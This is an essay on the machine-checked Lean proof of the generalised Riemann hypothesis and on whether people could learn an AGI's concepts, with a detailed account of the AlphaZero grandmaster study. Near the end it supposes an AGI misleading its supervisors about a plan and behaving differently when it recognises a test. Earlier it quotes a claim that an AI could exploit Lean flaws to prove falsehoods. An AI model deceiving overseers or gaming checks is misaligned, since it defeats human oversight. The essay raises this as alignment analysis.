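To answer the last question, the volunteers ran several kernels on an export of the proof. Compiling Lean source files runs whatever code they contain, and that code could in principle tamper with the result. An export is only a list of definitions and logical steps, so a checker can read it without running any code from the archive. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent kernel, nanoda, accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the five main results depend.

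The declaration of full confidence came before every check was complete. According to Maier, on the morning of 22 November two of Lean's own kernels were still checking the export, and Buzzard was waiting for the full Comparator run. But Lean had already accepted every module separately, and four kernels by other programmers had accepted the whole export. The outstanding runs mattered less after 26 November, when six kernels accepted a much shorter proof of the same five theorems.

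### Why bugs in Lean are a smaller worry than they look

A single flaw in a kernel can make any statement provable. Aaronson mentions past bugs that let people prove 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides of that equation by any number shows that the number is zero, so all numbers are equal. Every zero of the zeta function then has real part ½, which implies the Riemann hypothesis.

Lean accepted the bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September because of a flaw in a basic function for cutting pieces out of text. Trail of Bits, which found the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to test a method of reviewing code, stresses that it was not in the kernel's logic. Aaronson thinks that a sufficiently motivated AI system could almost certainly exploit flaws in Lean to prove a false statement.

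The separate kernels are the main protection against this. Programmers wrote them independently and, as Hindustan Times points out, in different languages. An invalid proof could pass all of them only by exploiting a different mistake in each, or one that every programmer made. The Lean Kernel Arena makes shared mistakes easier to find by testing kernels on small examples, including some that they should reject.

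Independent kernels would still all be wrong if Lean's underlying logic contained a contradiction. To address this, two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, each come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent, as mathematicians routinely assume. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who coordinated many of the checks, told Scientific American that the chance of anything fishy was "approximately zero". This seems justified, since few referees have had such strong evidence that a paper was correct.

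### What is still open

By about 1 December nobody had reported a substantive error, according to Root.cz. On 20 November the Clay Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved. Before it awards its prize, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass after publication, and the mathematical community must generally accept the solution, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. An archive of code on a personal website probably doesn't count as a qualifying publication, so an award before 2029 is very unlikely. The same rules apply to Navier–Stokes.

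The theorem is also narrower than some headlines suggested. Many number theorists use the name "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for a claim about much larger families of functions than Dirichlet's. On 29 November Axiom announced an extension to one such family, the zeta functions of certain number fields. Its Lean proof assumes three theorems from the literature, and someone still has to confirm that the code states them correctly.

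### A proof by one person

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had set out to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis without using AI. Masullo had shared it with other mathematicians months before, and Brian Conrad had been reading it for some time. Masullo's colleagues had planned to release it a year later.

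About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had written to him about problems they had found in the draft with the help of AI models. Torres, who reports this, does not describe the problems. thezvi adds that, by Masullo's own account, the manuscript is far from ready.

Alpöge's readers know that the theorem is true but have to work out why. Masullo's draft has chapters they can read and an author who knows what each part of the argument is for, but they don't know whether it works. If Masullo can repair it, the repaired proof will not make the hypothesis any more certain, though it might be the better way to learn why it is true, especially if it uses different ideas from Alpöge's.

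The problems also came to light quickly, whereas a referee might need months to check 940 pages. But some of the objections may be misreadings, and others may be gaps that the author can easily fill, so they do not yet settle whether the proof is correct.

### From code to explanation

Tao lists the three results of 20 November in order of how well people have digested them:

| Result | Written proof | Lean proof |
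|---|---|---|
| Blow-up for the Euler equations (fluids without friction) | Readable paper | Yes |
| Blow-up for Navier–Stokes | Readable in principle, but needs proper writing | Yes |
| Generalised Riemann hypothesis | None | Yes |

All three have machine-checked proofs, so the order reflects only how much a reader can learn from each. Tao expects the Riemann proof to take some time to digest, but points out that it at least has a human author to talk to.

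The first attempts to shorten the code failed. According to ITHome, volunteers found that the final argument made up only 6.6 per cent of it. The rest consisted of tools, many of them established theories that Mathlib lacked. Deleting everything that the main theorems did not use would have shortened the code by only about 8 per cent, and the trimmed version never compiled.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and other colleagues of Alpöge's at Anthropic released two rewrites, both produced by Claude under their direction. One has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original, and builds on an ordinary computer in an hour or two. The other has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be easier to read. Sernau explained that he had replaced defined terms with their definitions until he had one long, flat proof. He could then spot redundant steps that had been in different files, remove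 them and put defined terms back into the rest. Some parts needed entirely new arguments.

The first version was evidently so long because Claude had not tried to be brief, and the difficulty of the mathematics had little to do with it. The Pythagorean triples proof, by contrast, shrank only because its authors published instructions for regenerating it. Still, the people who shortened the Riemann proof say that no mathematician has read either new version through.

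Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, is trying to explain the proof in the language of classical number theory. With the help of three AI systems, he published 164 pages one day after the announcement and 265 pages the next day. He deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which he proves outright. This shows readers how the end of the argument works and exactly what is still unexplained. Others have produced complete accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI systems did much of the writing, and no independent mathematician has reviewed either account in full.

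Media reports had also estimated how long a readable proof would be. ITHome put the 76,000-line version at under 1,300 pages by assuming that the original code corresponded to 250,000 pages. The 250,000 figure was a joke, so the calculation is worthless, although the two complete accounts happen to be about as long as ITHome estimated.

### Will exposition catch up?

The most encouraging case so far is a theorem from the October release, in which OpenAI claimed to have ruled out Landau–Siegel zeros. These are hypothetical zeros of Dirichlet L-functions that lie very close to 1, far from the line where the zeros are expected to lie. Number theorists had tried for decades to rule them out. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on 5 November that mathematicians had since posted one simpler version of the proof after another. Ben Green of Oxford found an elegant one in conversation with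 OpenAI's model Astra and wrote that he claimed no human originality for it. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, shortened the proof to three pages. He said the brevity was a by-product of trying to use more elementary tools.

Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who wrote another version, said he generally doesn't read AI papers directly. To learn from such proofs, he asks an AI system for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks more questions when he gets stuck. This lets him ask questions as he would ask an author, which a written proof doesn't allow. The answers may be wrong, but a reader who works out the details has a good chance of noticing.

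Alpöge expects his own proof, too, to become massively simpler, perhaps immediately, and intends to write it up properly once he understands it. Sernau's rewriting supports his expectation that it will become simpler. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio observed that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. This makes it hard for any one person to follow, but almost every ingredient is already understood by someone.

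Aaronson is less hopeful about the pace. He thinks mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which will probably take years because they work "at biological speeds". Meanwhile, AI systems will keep producing new results. The Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI in mathematics, demands that people be able to explain a proof's central arguments. Alpöge's proof does not yet meet that standard. Maier wrote on 23 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end.

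Both views may turn out to be right about different theorems. Ambitious people will compete to explain the Riemann hypothesis for as long as it takes, and the Landau–Siegel proof was shortened within a month partly because specialists like Andrew Granville had wanted to know the answer for most of their careers. Most of the other results in the October release don't attract that kind of interest. An AI system could write an exposition of each, but it would pass on understanding only if somebody read it, and there are far more of these papers than specialists with a month to spare.

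## Would people be able to learn an AGI's concepts?

The Riemann proof seems to be built mostly from number theory that somebody already knew. Collas wrote in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (August 2026) that no AI system yet decided which definitions were worth making. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the full range of human intellectual work, would presumably form its own concepts. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, ask whether we would recognise those concepts and whether we could learn the ones we didn't.

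### Concepts in a brain-like AGI

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes asks whether people could learn the concepts of an AGI that learns roughly as a brain does, which he considers one way AGI might work. As Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains, he divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex, builds a world model, meaning a person's concepts and expectations about how things are and behave. It also makes plans and predicts how well they will work. The steering subsystem trains the learning subsystem through innate drives such as hunger. The programmers of a brain-like AGI would write the learning procedure and the drives, but not the world model, which would be an enormous web of learned connections without labels.

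Suppose such a system manages a hospital and proposes a new way to schedule operations. Before agreeing, people want to know what it expects to happen to the patients and whether that is why it prefers this plan. If its world model contains something that matches our concept of recovery, they can look for it and see how the system expects the plan to affect it. If the model groups outcomes in ways that don't match our concepts, they won't know where to look. They would have the same difficulty identifying the system's motives, because a goal such as helping patients has to refer to something in the model.

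Byrnes also expects a brain-like AGI to keep learning while people use it. A label that was right in January could be wrong by June. The system might have replaced its concept of recovery with several finer concepts and kept the old one only for routine cases. Inspectors who watched the old concept would see nothing wrong. Byrnes compares the task to judging how well Magnus Carlsen is playing chess from a printout of the connections in his brain.

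People could avoid having to learn the concepts by asking the system only for predictions in familiar terms, such as how many patients will be alive in a year. But they would have to think of every outcome they care about in advance, and they would need honest answers.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, has given the best-known argument for expecting an AGI's concepts to be familiar. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021), he suggests that only a small amount of the information about many systems matters far away from them, and that most of our concepts summarise exactly this information. For example, a person deciding whether to walk round a tree needs to know its position and rough size, not the arrangement of its cells.

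A biased coin shows why different learners might learn the same concepts. Suppose someone has flipped it 1,000 times and wants to predict the next hundred flips. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible records, but the only useful fact is the number of heads, which lies between 0 and 1,000. Any person, neural network or other learner that predicts as well as possible has to use this number or something equivalent. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are like this, so that very different learners will end up with roughly the same ones.

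If that is true, people could find the things they care about in an AGI's world model and refer to them there. In a discussion below *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, someone who is evidently Wentworth sees at least an 85 per cent chance that the things human values are about are natural abstractions. He is less sure about the values themselves. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* is even more optimistic, and predicts that the world model will be a separate module made of consistently formatted parts that people would recognise.

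Critics point out that people don't agree on their concepts. A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* thinks the strong form of the hypothesis is pretty much false, because languages, cultures and academic fields divide the world differently even though human brains are nearly the same. Wentworth could answer that these groups still share most of their everyday concepts. That is true of trees, but *A Test Suite for Concepts* says that people who work on the hypothesis like to discuss trees and teacups and very rarely mention friendship or goodness, which matter more for alignment.

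The coin example also shows that a good summary depends on what one wants to know. Someone who suspects the record is fake needs more than the number of heads. She will look at the lengths of the runs, because people who make up coin flips tend to avoid long ones. An AGI with other purposes, or with the means to predict things we can't, might likewise need summaries we have never had a use for.

So even if the hypothesis is right about the concepts we have, a more capable learner might also have others. An AGI could share our concept of a tree and still base its plans on concepts that nobody else has. Whether people could learn those concepts is a separate question, and experiments in chess provide some evidence on it.

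### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many close matches between the program's internal representations and human chess concepts, although it had never seen a human game. This supports Wentworth's view, at least for a small world with fixed rules.

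In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lack. They published the final version in PNAS as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They started with positions from AlphaZero's games where the program and a slightly weaker version of it chose different moves, because the ideas behind those moves must have developed late in training.

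AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many continuations. At each step, a layer of its neural network holds thousands of numbers. Schut and colleagues compared these numbers along the chosen continuation with those along worse ones, and looked for a weighted sum that was higher along the chosen one at every step. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, (3, 1, 4) on the chosen continuation and (3, 0, 5) on a worse one. The weights (0, 1, 0) would give 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The researchers favored weights that were mostly zero, and treated each set of weights they found as a candidate concept.

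Most candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. First they tested whether another program could learn each concept. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Then they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games described each remaining concept better than patterns from human games did. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving fewer than two in every hundred of the original candidates.

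Four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles, then tried to learn some of these concepts. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved a set of puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The paper gives their scores without names:

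| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, which justifies a detour that looks like a waste of time. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster found none of the four solutions for this concept before the lesson and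 two of four afterwards.

### What the grandmasters may have learned

These numbers are small. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least eight of the ten concepts that changed would show gains about once in 18 tries. Schut and colleagues call the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept statistically significant and give it a standard error of 0.12. That looks too low, because eight gains and two losses that add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles give a standard error of at least about 0.3, however they are distributed. They describe the study as a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger study.

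The cause of the improvement is also unclear. The grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, but think that players at this level look for such moves anyway. A comparison with a second group that studied other AlphaZero positions could have tested this. The researchers made such a comparison for the computer students, which learned much less from random positions, but they describe none for the grandmasters.

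The Lichess post suggests another explanation. A strong player may know an idea and still reject the move because she overlooks something several moves later. The grandmasters' mistakes would then show that AlphaZero calculates better, not that the grandmasters lacked a concept. The bishop move fits this explanation, since provoking a weakness is an old idea and only a long calculation shows that the move works here.

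The concepts are also hard to put into words. Schut and colleagues describe the bishop concept roughly as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, often by placing one's own pieces better. They warn that this description may be incomplete and that it isn't immediately clear what the concept's puzzles have in common. The grandmasters got better at solving the puzzles, but nobody tested whether they could explain the concept or teach it to another player. In mathematics, we would hesitate to say that someone understood a proof if they could use it but not explain it.

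I still count the result as modest evidence that experts can learn unfamiliar ideas from a stronger system. But a weaker program had already learned the ideas being taught, and Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters because they were about as close to AlphaZero's level as people could be. The experiment is therefore little evidence about whether people could learn concepts further from what they already know.

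### Other attempts at teaching and translation

In 1988, Donald Michie proposed a standard for how well a machine teaches people what it has learned. A weak machine learner improves its own performance, a strong one also expresses what it has learned in symbols, and an ultra-strong one teaches people so well that they perform better than they would by studying the examples alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) applies this standard to research, where the test is whether scientists taught by an AI system can solve problems or design experiments that were beyond them before. This is a good test because it doesn't depend on how convincing the AI's explanation sounds.

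Language models did not pass a test of this kind in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), which tried to teach people a general strategy for learning, choosing the most informative examples to look at next. People practised the strategy on electrical circuits by themselves, with explanations generated by an automated pipeline, or with short explanations by experts. They then applied it to two other subjects. The paper concludes that explanations generated by language models are not yet enough to teach the strategy. Newer models may well do better, but people already knew how to explain this strategy.

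A concept that one person has learned may also fail to spread to others. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) argues that a machine's strategy can enter human culture only if people can see that it is better, learn it and teach it to others. It reports that this happened in a task designed to meet these conditions. It contrasts this with AlphaFold, a program that predicts how proteins fold. Biologists use the predictions but have gained no new intuition about folding from them.

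Conversation with an AGI might help people learn its concepts. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a model teach its own concepts by giving examples and setting quizzes, after which people would try to predict how the concept applies to new cases. This proposal doesn't show that the method works for concepts beyond human knowledge.

Researchers can also try to read a language model's concepts directly. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* describes a model that the company built for this purpose. The model's internal state combines about 33,000 concepts that people had specified, about 100,000 that the model found in training, and a remainder. The company names a discovered concept by looking at the words most strongly associated with it. Some turned out to stand for British spellings or commands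 in a database language.

By the company's own account, people can put some of what a language model has learned into words. The rest has no labels. With this method, people can name a concept only if the words associated with it have an obvious theme, and all the examples are things we already had names for. A new concept might have no such theme. It might also have a misleading one because, as Schut and colleagues point out, any description in ordinary language will resemble concepts that people already have.

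A plausible label is not enough either. Guide Labs' *Interpretable Intelligence* shows the results of fifteen popular methods for highlighting the parts of an image that a network relied on. After the company replaced the network's last layer with random numbers, the methods still produced pictures that looked reasonable to people. Someone who relied on these pictures would believe she understood a network that was partly broken.

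### What mathematics can and can't show

The history of mathematics offers some evidence that people are slow to learn new concepts even from each other. Specialists who already knew Ricci flow needed years to work through Perelman's proof. LANA's members still can't follow a central step of IUT 14 years after Mochizuki posted his papers, despite help from one of his closest colleagues. These readers were able and motivated, and they had the same kind of brain as the author. One might expect people to find an AGI's concepts even harder to learn.

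But IUT is a doubtful example. If the proof of Corollary 3.12 has a gap, nobody has a justification for the disputed step that others could learn. The delay would then show how long it can take to establish that an argument is incomplete, which is a different problem. Other mathematicians did come to understand Perelman's proof, which was correct. So the evidence from mathematics supports the claim that only a few people may understand a concept for years, but it doesn't show that any correct concept has remained permanently impossible for others to learn.

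The proofs of 2026 don't show this either. According to Understanding AI, Tao said in March that people valued the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains either. The article also warns that the ability to prove theorems may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, in which case we would learn little from these proofs about how an AGI thinks.

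A more serious objection to the comparison is that mathematicians can check a result they don't understand. Anyone can run the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, whatever they think of Anthropic. Collas observes that this is unusual among the sciences, because people in other fields have to ask an AI company for access before they can test its claims. He says that taking responsibility for correctness is the easier half of the work, and that the other half, rebuilding the understanding in each reader, takes years.

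No such check exists for the hospital plan. People could try it for a year, but patients might die in the meantime, and the results would depend on many things besides the plan. Some parts of the plan can be tested in advance, such as a forecast of how many beds it will need. But no experiment can decide whether it is fair to let one patient wait longer so that two others can wait less, because that is a value judgment. The AI proofs are therefore probably the favourable case, since someone who doesn't understand a proof can still rely on the kernel to check it, while someone who doesn't understand a plan has to trust the planner or reject the plan.

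This is an inference from how plans and proofs differ, and nobody has observed it with an AGI. However, a system would have to persuade people to accept plans that nobody can check, whereas it has no need to explain a proof it can submit to Lean. Having to persuade people might make it better at explaining, but it might also make it better at persuading them without explaining anything.

### How an AGI would differ from a human inventor

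An AGI would probably be a more patient teacher than most inventors of difficult mathematics. Perelman withdrew after one lecture tour, and Mochizuki refused to lecture abroad. A machine could answer a thousand people at once and give each of them examples from a subject they know, which makes it more likely that people could learn its concepts. Mathematicians already learn this way from AI proofs, and Schut and colleagues suggest that the grandmasters might have learned more if they had been able to play their own moves and see how AlphaZero answered. But the experiment with circuits suggests that people don't always learn from an explanation they are given, and they would still have limited time to study, however patient the machine was.

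Researchers can also look inside a machine. If Mochizuki can't convey what he means, nobody can examine his brain to find out, but Schut and colleagues extracted AlphaZero's ideas without any explanation from the program. This is another reason to think people could learn an AGI's concepts, though the evidence comes from only one chess program. *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero*, a post that summarises their preprint, connects it with a problem alignment researchers have studied for years, that of how to find out what a system knows when people can't rely on what it tells them. But access to a system's internal numbers helps only if somebody can interpret them, and an AGI that kept learning would keep changing them.

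An AGI might form new concepts faster than people could learn them. The difference in speed between machine output and human reading is already visible in mathematics. Mochizuki's readers have had the same four papers, apart from revisions, since 2012, while OpenAI released hundreds of results on a single day in October. As an invented example, suppose specialists need a year to master one new concept and an AGI forms ten a year that matter for its plans. After five years the specialists would know five of the fifty, and some of those five might be out of date. People could gain time to learn by keeping an older version of the system to study and delaying the use of newer ones, but they would give up the newer versions' benefits in the meantime.

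The largest difference may be that an AGI could have reasons to mislead its pupils. Readers of a mathematical paper normally assume the author is sincere, and even Mochizuki's harshest critics mostly argue that he is mistaken rather than dishonest. An AGI whose goals differed from its supervisors' might describe a plan in familiar, harmless terms because they would stop it if they understood the plan. We can't tell how likely this is from the mathematical cases or the chess study. If it happened, the AGI's patience would become a disadvantage, because more teaching would give it more opportunities to mislead.

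The chess experiment could not have detected this. Schut and colleagues marked an answer as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's, so a grandmaster who had learned a bad idea from the program would have scored just as well. In chess, one can play the position out and see who wins. With a plan, one could at least test whether the explanation predicts what the system does in new cases. But if an explanation is right 99 per cent of the time, a test with 12 random examples will miss the exceptions about 89 per cent of the time, and it takes about 300 examples to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. These figures assume that the exceptions turn up at random, but a system that could recognise a test might behave as it had explained during the test and differently afterwards.
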